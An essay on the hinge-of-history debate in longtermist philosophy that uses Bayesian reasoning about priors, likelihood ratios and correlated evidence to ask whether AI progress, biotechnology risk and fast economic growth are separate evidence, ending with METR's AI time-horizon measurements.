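# Do AI progress, biotechnology risk and accelerating growth count as separate evidence that we live at the hinge of history?

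## The claim that we live at the hinge of history, and how strong the evidence must be

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that, given a very long future, people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. Philosophers debate it mostly within longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very long-run future. Civilisation could last for millions or even billions of years. If it does, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, and the hypothesis implies that the few generations alive now can affect how all those later lives go.

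The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. "We live during the hinge of history," he wrote near the end of the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), because after two centuries of scientific and technological discovery, "the world has never changed as fast." He expected that people would soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He thought that if they act wisely for the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. Parfit had made a shorter version of the claim in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union he suggested that this may be the most critical part of the history of the universe, since we may be the only rational beings in it. MacAskill (2020) observes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that Parfit's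 books simply assert the claim in passing, and that the talk adds only one argument, that a species on a single planet is exposed to disasters such as a large asteroid.

Parfit gave one reason, the speed of scientific and technological change, and he was referring to the next few centuries rather than the people now alive.

### What it means to be influential

William MacAskill, also a philosopher, wanted a version of the claim that could guide a decision. Someone who cares about the long-run future can spend money on it today or invest the money and pass a larger sum to like-minded successors. At a real return of 5% a year, a sum grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so there needs to be a good reason to spend now, and one would be that the present is unusually influential. MacAskill therefore defines the influence of a time as the expected good that a person can do by spending a unit of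 resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. (Expected good is the sum of the good in each possible outcome, weighted by its probability.) Investing includes both saving money and using one's time to recruit more impartial altruists. MacAskill (2019) gave an earlier version on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, where one time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist living at the first time than to one living at the second.

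This definition combines how much people at a given time could affect the long-run future with how well they understand what they could do. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but was not highly influential in MacAskill's sense. AI, biotechnology and growth bear almost entirely on the first part of the definition. *Present pivotality* here means the corresponding part of the hinge claim, that people can now affect the long-run future to an unusual degree. Someone could accept present pivotality and still think that we understand too little to use it.

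In *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) tested six definitions from the literature and a new one of their own on whether they centre on human agency, whether they bear on decisions, and what they imply for the use of resources. None of the seven met all three criteria. They conclude that strong action against present risks does not depend on ours being the most critical moment in history. They may well be right about action, but this leaves open how likely it is that the present is pivotal.

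### Two stories behind the claim

MacAskill traces the belief that we live at the hinge of history to two stories. The three facts about AI, biotechnology and growth are persuasive mainly because of these stories.

On the *time of perils* story, humanity is passing through a limited period of unusually high extinction risk and will reach lasting safety if it survives. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets gaining the power to destroy themselves and then either limiting that power or perishing. In the story, humanity's period of danger began with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens would add to it, and wiser institutions or settlements on other planets would end it within a few centuries. The story requires more than high risk. If the risk will be higher still in some later century, people's actions then matter more than ours. If it stays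 high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect. If nobody can reduce it, it gives nobody any influence.

The *lock-in* story concerns an event after which nobody can change the values or powers that shape civilisation. In the version that MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI, the event is the arrival of an AI system that improves its own intelligence until it far exceeds that of all humanity. Its goals, or those of whoever controls it, then determine what happens to the accessible universe. A more general version, which MacAskill credits to Carl Shulman, covers any technique for engineering the values of the next generation, including genetic engineering and advanced brainwashing. On the lock-in story, influence stays close to flat throughout history except for one spike at roughly the present. MacAskill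 finds this astonishing, and his argument against the hypothesis is largely an attempt to work out how surprising it should be.

### Priors, odds and likelihood ratios

That takes a little probability theory. A *prior* is the probability that someone gives to a claim before counting the evidence in question. The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, also called a Bayes factor: the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The rule that joins them is simplest in odds:

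odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a coin dealer knows that 1 in 1,000 coins in a large lot is forged, and that 80% of forgeries weigh light, as do 4% of genuine coins because of wear. She weighs one coin and finds it light. That result is 20 times as likely if the coin is forged as if it is genuine (0.80 / 0.04), so the likelihood ratio is 20. The odds of forgery rise from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 1 in 51, so the coin is still almost certainly genuine. To raise the probability to 1 in 10, or odds of 1:9, she would need a likelihood ratio of 111.

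(A footnote in MacAskill's paper defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence over the probability of its negation given the evidence. That quantity is the odds after the evidence. His calculations use the ratio as defined here.)

### MacAskill's uniform prior

MacAskill bases his prior on Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption, which says that before looking at the evidence, a person should reason as if she were a random draw from everyone who ever lives. If there are *n* people in all, her chance of being among the *m* most influential is *m*/*n*, just as the prior chance that a given Scot is one of the hundred funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million.

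The prior then depends on *n*. In the 2019 post MacAskill counted centuries. He assumed that civilisation could last at most a trillion years, until the last stars form, and gave it a 0.01% chance of lasting that long, which makes a million centuries in expectation. Because later centuries have less future left to influence, he counted only the first tenth of them as candidates, which gave a prior of 1 in 100,000 that ours is the most influential century. In the paper he counts people. If people settled a thousandth of the Milky Way's stars, each at Earth's population, there would be a trillion trillion people to come, and the prior for being among the million most influential would be 1 in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it would still be as low as 1 in 100 million.

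We can reasonably believe something that has a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior of about 1 in 10^68, yet we believe our eyes when we see it dealt. But MacAskill argues that the hinge claim is also "fishy", like a pack dealt in perfect order, which would be quite likely if nobody had shuffled it. For the hinge claim, the rival explanation is that we reason badly about our own importance. Events around us are more vivid than distant ones, and people who want more done about extinction risk have a motive to find the risk large. People have also thought this way before. Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, urged his ruler to unify China because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages." If people at unexceptional times often think they live at such a moment, there is a fair chance that we would think so even if the hinge hypothesis were false.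 This limits the likelihood ratio, which MacAskill suggests is about 100 at most.

### Ord's declining prior

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, argued in a comment on MacAskill's 2019 post that its conclusion depended mostly on the prior and that the prior was wrong. He said that when a range has no limit in one direction, the prior should decline in that direction rather than stay level up to an arbitrary end point. He expected a decline in this case in particular because extinction and lock-in can each happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one.

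Ord assumes that the decisive event, if it has not happened already, has the same chance of happening in every period. If we knew that chance, the probability that the event *first* happens in a given period would fall exponentially with time. Since we do not know it, we can spread our belief evenly over all values from 0 to 1. This gives Laplace's law of succession: after *n* periods without the event, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(*n* + 2). Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives 1/(2*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000 under Laplace's law or 1 in 4,000 under the Jeffreys prior.

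Ord then measures time differently. He thinks it should be counted in lives lived rather than seconds, and he estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. By that measure, the coming century is about a twentieth of human history so far, and the prior rises to 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with the Jeffreys version. The hundredfold increase comes entirely from population growth.

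MacAskill raised several objections, some of them hard to answer. The law gives silly answers for other superlatives. The first human being would have had to give a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even while expecting billions of successors. Its results also depend on whether one starts counting at the industrial revolution, the first *Homo sapiens* or the first mammals. Its probabilities need not add up to one. If exactly three people will ever live, it gives the first a 1/2 chance of being the most influential, and the total for all three is 3/4, although one of them must be. It also lets one multiply hypotheses, since a lock-in of Kantian values and a lock-in of fascist values would each receive the same probability as a lock-in of any kind.

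Ord's replies narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. He would use the law only where the total population is radically uncertain or where one occurrence excludes later ones, not for arbitrary superlatives. He argued that the starting date matters less when one counts lives, because early populations were so small. For the overlapping hypotheses, he would first estimate the span over which each has an even chance of happening, and then use the law only to account for the time that has passed. He also said that the exact formula was an illustration. His main claim was the weaker one that the prior should decline, and that if it does, MacAskill cannot dismiss the hypothesis on priors alone.

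When asked how probable his prior made it that the most influential century was already in the past, Ord answered that the probability was quite high. Under Laplace's law, counted in centuries, the chance of getting through 2,000 of them without the event is 1 in 2,001. Ord admitted that this "reflects poorly on the prior," although he did not think it ruled the prior out.

Much of the disagreement arises because Ord and MacAskill attach their priors to different propositions. Ord's prior is for extinction or lock-in happening this century, while MacAskill's is for our being among the most influential people who ever live. Another commenter illustrated the difference with the name Steve. The first year in which anyone is called Steve should come early in the history of Steves, but the year with the most Steves could fall anywhere. A declining prior suits the hinge if it is the first occurrence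 of something irreversible. The case for decline is weaker if the hinge is only the time of greatest influence, but some of it remains because earlier people have more of the future ahead of them.

A person unsure which prior to use might mix them. With illustrative weights of 10% on Ord's 1 in 20 and 90% on MacAskill's 1 in 100,000, the result is about 1 in 200, hundreds of times MacAskill's figure. Ord used this argument, then granted that it depends on when the mixing takes place. If Ord's model had its 10% weight at the dawn of humanity, all the lives lived since without the event count against it. When time is measured in lives lived, the model's probability that the event would not have happened yet is about 1 in 21. Its weight therefore falls to about 0.5%, and the mixture falls to roughly 1 in 4,000, still 25 times MacAskill's figure. The mixture is well above the uniform prior either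 way, but its exact value is unreliable.

### Mogensen's reply

Andreas Mogensen, a colleague of MacAskill's at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, accepts the Self-Sampling Assumption but disputes how MacAskill uses it. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) starts with the wording of MacAskill's hypothesis, which is that we are among the most influential out of a truly astronomical number of people. If that is true, then that many people will exist. Anyone who knew it was true would therefore have no reason to worry about extinction this century, whereas for Parfit the hinge was a time when survival is in doubt.

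Mogensen shows that the tiny prior no longer follows if the argument is repaired in the natural way, by claiming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. If *N* is the number of people, the Self-Sampling Assumption gives a probability of 1/*n* for each possible size *n*. The correct prior is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely each size is, which is E(1/*N*) and not 1/E(*N*). These can differ greatly, because small populations contribute most to E(1/*N*) and large ones to E(*N*). Suppose the number of people who will ever live is equally likely to be ten or a million. The expected number is about 500,000, and one over that is 2 in a million, but the average of 1/10 and 1/1,000,000 is about 5%.

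Mogensen then supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. For someone alive today, the prior probability of being among the million most influential people from now on is then at least 0.1 × (1 million / 7.7 billion), or about 1 in 77,000. That is thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's 1 in a million trillion. The same reasoning applied to generations instead of individuals gives at least 10%, because a last generation is trivially the most influential of those that remain.

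Most of that 10% comes from worlds in which the last generation counts as the most influential by default, whether or not it could have done anything to save itself, so it is not a high prior for a hinge of history in any interesting sense. MacAskill had already reworded his 2019 argument in March 2020. In the new version, the 1/*n* prior applies only if civilisation lasts for *n* centuries, and the claim under test is that we live in the most influential century *and* have an enormous future ahead. This answers the objection in Shlegeris's *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (2020) that the prior in MacAskill's post made extinction this century almost impossible. It does not answer Mogensen's objection that the reworded claim is no longer Parfit's.

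Even for the version of the claim that assumes an enormous future, a tiny prior is less of an obstacle than it looks. According to the review of the debate in *We should act as if we live at the hinge of history*, Shlegeris also argued that the surprising thing is how early in history we live, and that once we accept this, a hinge nearby is not so unlikely. An illustrative calculation shows why, using MacAskill's figure of a trillion trillion people and assuming that each of the million most influential has a 50% chance of being among the first 100 billion. We are among the first 100 billion or so. The probability of this is 1/2 if we belong to the influential million and about 1 in 10 trillion if we do not, a likelihood ratio of 5 trillion. It raises the prior from 1 in a million trillion to about 1 in 200,000. If the 50% were one in a thousand instead, the ratio would still be 10 billion.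 Enormous ratios are therefore not as rare as a comparison with clinical trials suggests, but 1 in 200,000 is still small, and the rest of the evidence has to raise it further. MacAskill agrees that living early, on a single planet, calls for a major update. A commenter on his post replied that being so early is itself suspicious, and that a short future, or our living in a simulation, would explain it without any hinge.

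MacAskill also argues, without relying on the prior, that influence has risen through history as knowledge has grown. A longtermist would rather that an educated European of 1600, who believed in werewolves and storms raised by witches, had passed money on to us than spent it on the far future himself, and our successors will probably see us the same way. This is evidence against the claim that we live at the hinge of history, with a likelihood ratio below one. Mogensen doubts that the evidence is strong. The good that earlier people could do by shaping their successors seems to count as investment, which the definition excludes, and MacAskill never says clearly where investment ends. MacAskill also compares spending at one date with spending at another, but a donor chooses between spending and investing at the same date.

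### The bar each prior sets

MacAskill treats 10% as the probability at which belief in the hypothesis becomes significant. The table shows the likelihood ratio that all the evidence combined must reach to raise each prior to 10%. The last row is from the forum post *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, which starts from the premise that donors cannot pass money on for much longer than a thousand years. If there is one 20-year window in the next thousand years when spending is better than saving, the prior that we are in it is 1 in 50.

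| Prior | Probability before the evidence | Ratio needed to reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, per person | 1 in 100 million | about 11 million |
| MacAskill, per century | 1 in 100,000 | about 11,000 |
| Ord, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000 | about 220 to 440 |
| Ord, counting lives | 1 in 20 to 1 in 40 | about 2 to 4 |
| Next thousand years only | 1 in 50 | about 5 |

MacAskill rounds the first two ratios to 10 million and 10,000. Raising the target from 1 in 10 to an even chance multiplies every ratio in the table by nine, so the order of the rows stays the same.

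For comparison, a randomised controlled trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for a publishable result, has a likelihood ratio of about 3 under reasonable assumptions, and statisticians by convention call a ratio of 100 decisive. A ratio of 3 would raise the probability from MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100,000 for a century to 3 in 100,000, and from Ord's prior of 1 in 20 to about 14%, which is already past the bar. MacAskill argued that the case for the hypothesis rests on informal arguments, without data or well-understood mechanisms, and that one could hardly give them thousands of times the weight of a good trial. This objection is strong on his prior but hardly matters on Ord's.

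MacAskill has since shifted his view. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him about five years after the article and headed one part of the transcript "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history."

### Three pieces of evidence

Three developments could be evidence that we live at the hinge of history. AI has progressed rapidly, and on the lock-in story, the first superintelligent system determines who or what shapes the future. Synthetic biology is making it possible to create pathogens that could kill everyone, which is the kind of danger the time of perils story requires. Economic growth has sped up over the millennia, and the long-run trend suggests that it will peak fairly soon and then slow.

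Suppose, for illustration, that AI progress, biotechnology risk and accelerating growth each have a likelihood ratio of 20. We can multiply the three ratios only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one piece doesn't change the probability of the others. If they are, the combined ratio is 8,000, and MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100,000 rises to about 7%, not far short of the bar. If all three are signs of the one fact that Parfit named, that technology is changing very fast, the right ratio may be closer to 20. With a ratio of 20, MacAskill's prior rises only to 1 in 5,000. Ord's prior of 1 in 20 rises to near certainty with a ratio of 8,000, but only to roughly an even chance with a ratio of 20. Similarly, if the coin dealer weighs her coin twice on the same scale and it comes out light both times, she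 can't multiply two ratios of 20 to get 400, because a single fault in the scale could explain both readings.

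## Rules for combining evidence that may share a cause

The coin dealer's second reading has a likelihood ratio close to 1 *given the first*, because a coin that weighed light once will almost surely weigh light again on the same scale, whether it is forged or genuine. The chain rule is the general form of this reasoning. For three pieces of evidence:

joint ratio = ratio of the first × ratio of the second given the first × ratio of the third given the first two

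We calculate each later ratio by taking the earlier pieces of evidence as known. This rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for every kind of evidence. The order in which we take the pieces may change the separate ratios but not their product.

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, use the example of a plane crash that has an even chance of being sabotage. Two experts, Bailey and Campbell, examine the site, each with an error rate of 20%. If they work separately and both report sabotage, each report has a likelihood ratio of 4 (0.8 / 0.2), so the joint ratio is 16 and the probability of sabotage rises to 94%. If Bailey instead reads Campbell's report first, this might halve her error rate when Campbell is right and double it when Campbell is wrong. Campbell's report of sabotage still has a ratio of 4. Bailey then also reports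 sabotage with probability 0.9 if there was sabotage and 0.4 if there was none, so her report has a ratio of 2.25. The joint ratio is 9, and the probability of sabotage is 90%.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence requires the pieces to be independent both if the claim is true and if it is false. The second case is easy to neglect, but the joint ratio depends just as much on how often the same pieces would occur together if we did not live at the hinge of history.

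### Three signs of one cause

In *The Direction of Time* (1956), the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach held that when events coincide more often than chance would allow and neither causes the other, we should look for a common cause. If both lamps in a room go out at once, a blown fuse is a likelier explanation than two bulbs failing at the same moment. Once we know that the fuse has blown, the failure of one lamp gives us no further information about the other. In the same way, a fact *screens off* evidence from a claim if the evidence no longer bears on the claim once we know the fact.

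A small model shows how a common cause affects the joint ratio. Let T be the proposition that we live in a fast-technology era, a period, starting about 250 years ago, in which technology and output grow far faster than they can over the long run. Suppose that T has probability 0.9 if the hinge claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. Suppose also that each of three possible signs of T has probability 0.8 if T is true and 0.05 if it is false, and that the signs are connected to one another and to the hinge claim only through T. These numbers are illustrative.

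If the claim is true, the probability of a given sign is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725. If it is false, the probability is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0575. Each sign alone therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 12.6. The table compares multiplying that ratio by itself with the true joint ratio.

| Signs observed | Ratio if we multiply | True joint ratio | Factor added by the latest sign |
|---|---|---|---|
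| 1 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 2 | about 160 | 65 | 5.1 |
| 3 | about 2,000 | 88 | 1.35 |
| 4 | about 25,000 | 89.9 | 1.02 |

Later signs add little because the earlier ones have already made T probable. If the claim is false, the probability of T starts at 1% and rises to 14% after one sign, 72% after two and 98% after three. So after finding two signs, we should expect to find the third even in a world without a hinge.

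Nearly all of the dependence between the signs arises if the claim is false. If the claim is true, T is probable from the start, so seeing one sign raises the probability of the next only from 0.73 to 0.79. If the claim is false, one sign raises it from 0.06 to 0.15, and a second raises it to 0.59. Someone who checked for independence only on the assumption that we live at the hinge would therefore find almost no dependence.

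From the prior of 1 in 100,000, multiplying the three ratios gives a probability of about 2%, while the true joint ratio gives about 0.09%. From Ord's prior of 1 in 20, multiplying gives 99% and the true joint ratio gives 82%. A single sign would give 40%. Double counting therefore matters much less to someone who starts from Ord's prior.

The signs bear on the claim only through T. However many we add, their joint ratio can't exceed 90, the ratio we would get from knowing T for certain (0.9 / 0.01). Someone who has already counted the fact that technology is changing very fast, which was Parfit's own reason for the claim, should therefore give each further sign a ratio of exactly 1.

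The ceiling depends on the numbers, but there is always one if T could also hold in a world without a hinge. If T had a probability of 0.1 in such a world, the ceiling would fall to 9. Each sign would have a ratio of 5.8, and multiplying the three would give 195, but the true joint ratio would be just under 9. The amount of double counting also depends on how clearly each sign reveals T. If we keep the original figures but assume that each sign turns up 20% of the time without T instead of 5%, each has a ratio of only 3.6. Multiplying then gives 46, and the true joint ratio is 35. Noisy signs of a common cause are nearly as good as independent ones until together they have established that cause, so a common cause alone doesn't show that three signs count as one.

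The ceiling also depends on the signs being relevant to the claim only as evidence of T. If any of them is relevant in another way too, the joint ratio can exceed the ceiling.

### How many independent sources the evidence is worth

Statisticians met the same problem when they combined forecasts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed sources whose errors are correlated and showed that together they are equivalent to a smaller number of independent sources. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the formula for the case in which every pair of *J* sources has the same correlation ρ:

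equivalent number of independent sources = *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation ρ of 0.8, three sources are worth about 1.15 independent ones and a hundred are worth about 1.25. No number of sources can be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, which is 1.25 here. The model of T has the same kind of ceiling.

High correlations seem to be common among experts. In one study that Broomell and Budescu describe, thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. By the formula, thirteen forecasters with that correlation count as about 1.6 independent ones. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures probably overstate the problem, because good forecasters also agree when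 they are all close to the truth, and the formula concerns only the correlation of their errors. But experts do share training, data and statistical methods, which give them some of the same errors, so an adviser who thinks differently from the rest can add more than one who is individually more accurate.

The formula is for numerical estimates, but we can do a similar calculation with likelihood ratios. The ratios of conditionally independent pieces of evidence multiply, so their logarithms add, and we can work out how many independent signs of the same strength would give as much support as the signs we have. For the three signs of T, the answer is about 1.8 (log 88 / log 12.6). For the noisier signs in the last variation, it is about 2.8. Not every measure of support can be used this way. Fitelson argues in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* that natural constraints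 on independent evidence rule out all but a very small class of Bayesian measures.

### Evidence for different routes

Evidence can also support different ways for a claim to be true. Suppose a doctor suspects that a patient has heart disease or kidney disease, is sure the patient doesn't have both, and thinks the two equally likely if the patient is ill. A heart test gives a result 100 times as probable with heart disease as in a healthy person. A kidney test gives a result 20 times as probable with kidney disease as in a healthy person. Neither disease affects the test for the other.

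The ratio for illness is 60, the average of 100 and 20, rather than their product, 2,000. Whichever disease the patient has, one of the two positive results is a false alarm. The two results together are 100 times as probable in a patient with heart disease as in a healthy person, and 20 times as probable in a patient with kidney disease.

In general, the joint ratio for a claim with several exclusive routes is the average of the ratios for the routes, weighted by how likely each route is if the claim is true, so it can't exceed the ratio for the best-supported route. If the doctor thought heart disease nine times as likely as kidney disease, the ratio would be 92, and with the weights reversed it would be 28. Taken separately, the heart test has a ratio of 50.5 for illness and the kidney test 10.5, because each is uninformative half the time. Multiplying these gives about 530, which is also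 far too high.

The result changes if both routes can be true at once. If the doctor gave a 1% chance to the patient having both diseases and split the remaining 99% equally between the two diseases alone, the ratio would be about 79. The 1% case contributes 20 of the 79, because in that case the ratios multiply.

The two stories behind the hinge claim, the time of perils and lock-in, are routes in this sense. Evidence that we face an unusual risk of extinction and evidence that someone may soon lock in their values each add to the total through their own route, but neither makes the other stronger evidence for the claim.

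### A mistake that would produce every piece

Errors in our own reasoning also limit the joint ratio. Suppose there is a probability *e* that we would mistakenly reach the same conclusion if the claim were false. The evidence then has a probability of at least *e* if the claim is false and at most 1 if it is true, so the joint ratio is at most 1/*e*. If *e* is 1%, the ratio can't exceed 100, however many arguments we add, as long as the same mistake could have produced them all.

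This is how MacAskill's charge that the hinge claim is "fishy" turns into a number. When a pack of cards comes out in perfect order, we compare two products:

- the probability that nobody shuffled the pack, times the probability of perfect order if nobody did
- the probability that somebody shuffled the pack, times the probability of perfect order if somebody did

If a new pack of cards is found in its original order, it was almost certainly never shuffled. Even if only one new pack in a million goes unshuffled, that explanation is about 10^62 times more likely than a shuffle that happened to produce the original order, because a shuffle has only a 1 in 10^68 chance of doing so. MacAskill similarly compares the chance that we live at the hinge of history with the chance that bad reasoning led us to think so. Bad reasoning is the better explanation unless we are very sure that we reason well,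 and he doubts that we can be, since people do not have a good record of judging how important the events of their own time will prove to be.

We can estimate *e* in the same two steps. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that our reasoning about our own importance is badly biased, and biased reasoners conclude half the time that they live at the hinge, then *e* is 10% and the joint ratio is at most 10. This raises the prior of 1 in 100,000 to at most 1 in 10,000. Raising it to 10% would require *e* to be below 1 in 11,000, and few people could claim to be so reliable on a question like this. Ord's prior of 1 in 20 reaches 10% with a ratio of about 2, which is possible if *e* is less than about a half.

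This cap applies only as far as the mistake could affect the evidence. People's sense of their own importance did not produce the statistics on economic growth, although it may influence what they infer from them. If three pieces of evidence each had an independent 10% chance of error, their combined cap would be 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, but if a single error with a 10% chance could affect all three, the combined cap would be 10.

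Two experiments can share some sources of error but not others. In 2011, OPERA, an experiment that timed neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory, found them apparently travelling faster than light. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, notes that another experiment, ICARUS, used the same beam with a different detector. A fault in the beam could have misled both teams, but the fault was in OPERA's own equipment, so ICARUS could help to expose it. To judge how much a new argument for the hinge claim adds, we should similarly ask which sources of error it shares with the arguments we already have.

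The cap applies to very large ratios too. In the calculation about how early we live, being among the first 100 billion people had a ratio of 5 trillion. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that people in a world without a hinge would wrongly believe they were that early, for example because they live in a simulation of the past, the ratio is at most a million. The prior of 1 in a million trillion then rises to at most 1 in a trillion, instead of 1 in 200,000.

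### When dependence makes the evidence stronger

Dependence between pieces of evidence can strengthen a case. Suppose three bank clerks are each away from work one day in five, and a detective wants to know whether they are working together. If they are not, their absences are independent, and the chance that all three are away on the day of a robbery is 1 in 125. If they are, they take the same days off, and the chance is 1 in 5. The three absences together are therefore 25 times as likely if the clerks are working together. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for the separate absences would miss this. Each clerk's absence is equally likely either way, so each ratio is 1 and the product is also 1.

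The difference lies in whether the pieces tend to occur together if the claim is true or if it is false. For two pieces of evidence:

joint ratio = product of the two separate ratios × (clustering if the claim is true / clustering if it is false)

Clustering here means how many times more often the two pieces of evidence occur together than they would if they were independent. For two signs of T, it is 1.10 if the claim is true and 2.68 if it is false, so the joint ratio is 65 rather than the 159 that multiplication gives. If T could occur only when the claim was true, the signs would cluster only in that case, and together they would be stronger evidence than multiplication suggests. Someone who thinks that AI progress, dangerous biotechnology and fast growth reinforce one another as evidence therefore also has to assume that they would seldom occur together if we did not live at the hinge.

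Agreement can also strengthen evidence by showing that a source is reliable. Claveau examines a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which two sources both report that a hypothesis is true. A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable one gives a positive report with a fixed probability, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Suppose each source has a 10% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report 10% of the time. If the two sources are reliable or unreliable independently of each other, two positive reports have a joint ratio of about 4.5. If they are either both reliable or both unreliable, the ratio is about 12, because two unreliable sources would both give positive reports only 1% of the time, so agreement is a good sign that both are reliable. When both probabilities are 50%, independent sources have the higher ratio,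 9 compared with 5 for sources that share their reliability.

Claveau objects that unreliable sources in science rarely behave like this. An economist who computes the same correlation twice from the same data will get the same answer. If the first answer is misleading, perhaps because some third factor drives both variables, the second is misleading in the same way. When sources share a systematic fault like this, the repeated report adds nothing. With the 10% figures, the joint ratio stays at about 2.1, the ratio of one report, while independent sources still give 4.5. The usual preference for varied evidence therefore holds when comparing sources that share all their faults with sources that share none. Claveau finds that it can still fail when sources share some faults but not others.

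Our judgements of our own importance look more like the economist's correlation than a random reporter. The biases that MacAskill describes, the vividness of present events and the wish to see more done about extinction risk, push every assessment in the same direction, so agreement among several arguments is little evidence that these biases are absent.

### Why people count the same evidence twice

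People often combine evidence with a shared cause incorrectly, even when they know how the evidence arose. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this in a laboratory at the University of Bonn, mostly with students. Participants estimated an unknown number and earned more money the closer they came. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and unbiased signal. One group saw the four signals. The other saw A's signal and three averages, of A with B, A with C and A with D. The second group could use A's signal to work out the other three, so both groups had the same information. Before starting, everyone had to answer control questions correctly, including some that asked them to calculate the messages from example signals.

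In one task the true number was 10, and the first group saw the signals 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12 and the average of 12 with each of the other signals (10.5, 11 and 6). These four figures average 9.88 because the high signal enters all of them. The median estimate was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. In nine of the ten tasks, the groups' estimates differed significantly in the direction that double counting predicts. In the baseline version, double counting cost the second group about €2.70 each, almost half of what participants earned on average beyond the fixed fee.

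Enke and Zimmermann measured the mistake on a scale where 0 means treating the information correctly and 1 means treating the four messages as independent. The median was 0.68 in the group that saw averages and 0.05 in the other. Most people were close to one end or the other. Tripling the payments made participants spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the mistake.

Participants made the mistake mostly because they failed to notice that they were seeing the same signal several times, or did not think through what followed from it, and less because the arithmetic was hard. The mistake disappeared with only two computers and one average. It came back when Enke and Zimmermann kept the two computers but had three intermediaries pass on different mixtures of the same two signals, although the calculation was no harder. When the same people did some tasks with independent signals and some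 with averages, and were instructed to watch which kind they had, the mistake shrank by 0.25 on the scale. Someone who reads separate essays on AI, engineered pathogens and economic growth gets no such instructions and is not told which signals the essays share.

Pilditch and colleagues found that people also miss cases in which dependence strengthens the evidence. They told 200 Americans the story of the plane crash and asked which supported sabotage more, a report Bailey wrote after seeing Campbell's or one she wrote without seeing it. On the study's own figures, the informed report was better evidence both when only Bailey's report was available, where the probability of sabotage was 84% rather than 80%, and when Campbell's report contradicted hers, where it was 60% rather than 50%. Because participants might disagree about how much seeing Campbell's report would change Bailey's error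 rate, the researchers first asked each of them for an estimate and used it to work out that participant's right answer. Participants chose the right answer 34% of the time when only Bailey's report was available and 36% when the reports conflicted, about what they would have got by guessing among the three options. When the reports agreed, they chose it 46% of the time.

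## Weighing the evidence from AI progress

People who cite AI progress as a reason to think that we live at the hinge of history may mean measurements, such as the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, or the forecast that machines will soon replace human researchers, or the conclusion that AI makes our time pivotal. Only the measurements are evidence. A forecast that extends a measured trend adds no information to the trend, so anyone who counts both makes the same mistake as the participants in Bonn who treated overlapping averages as separate signals.

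### What researchers have measured

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. METR hires skilled professionals to complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time the professionals need. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon, found the same way, rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026, according to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

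Time horizons are easy to misread. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a newcomer to a project could finish in two hours, and someone who already knows the project may need much less time. A system also doesn't have an even chance of completing every task at its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

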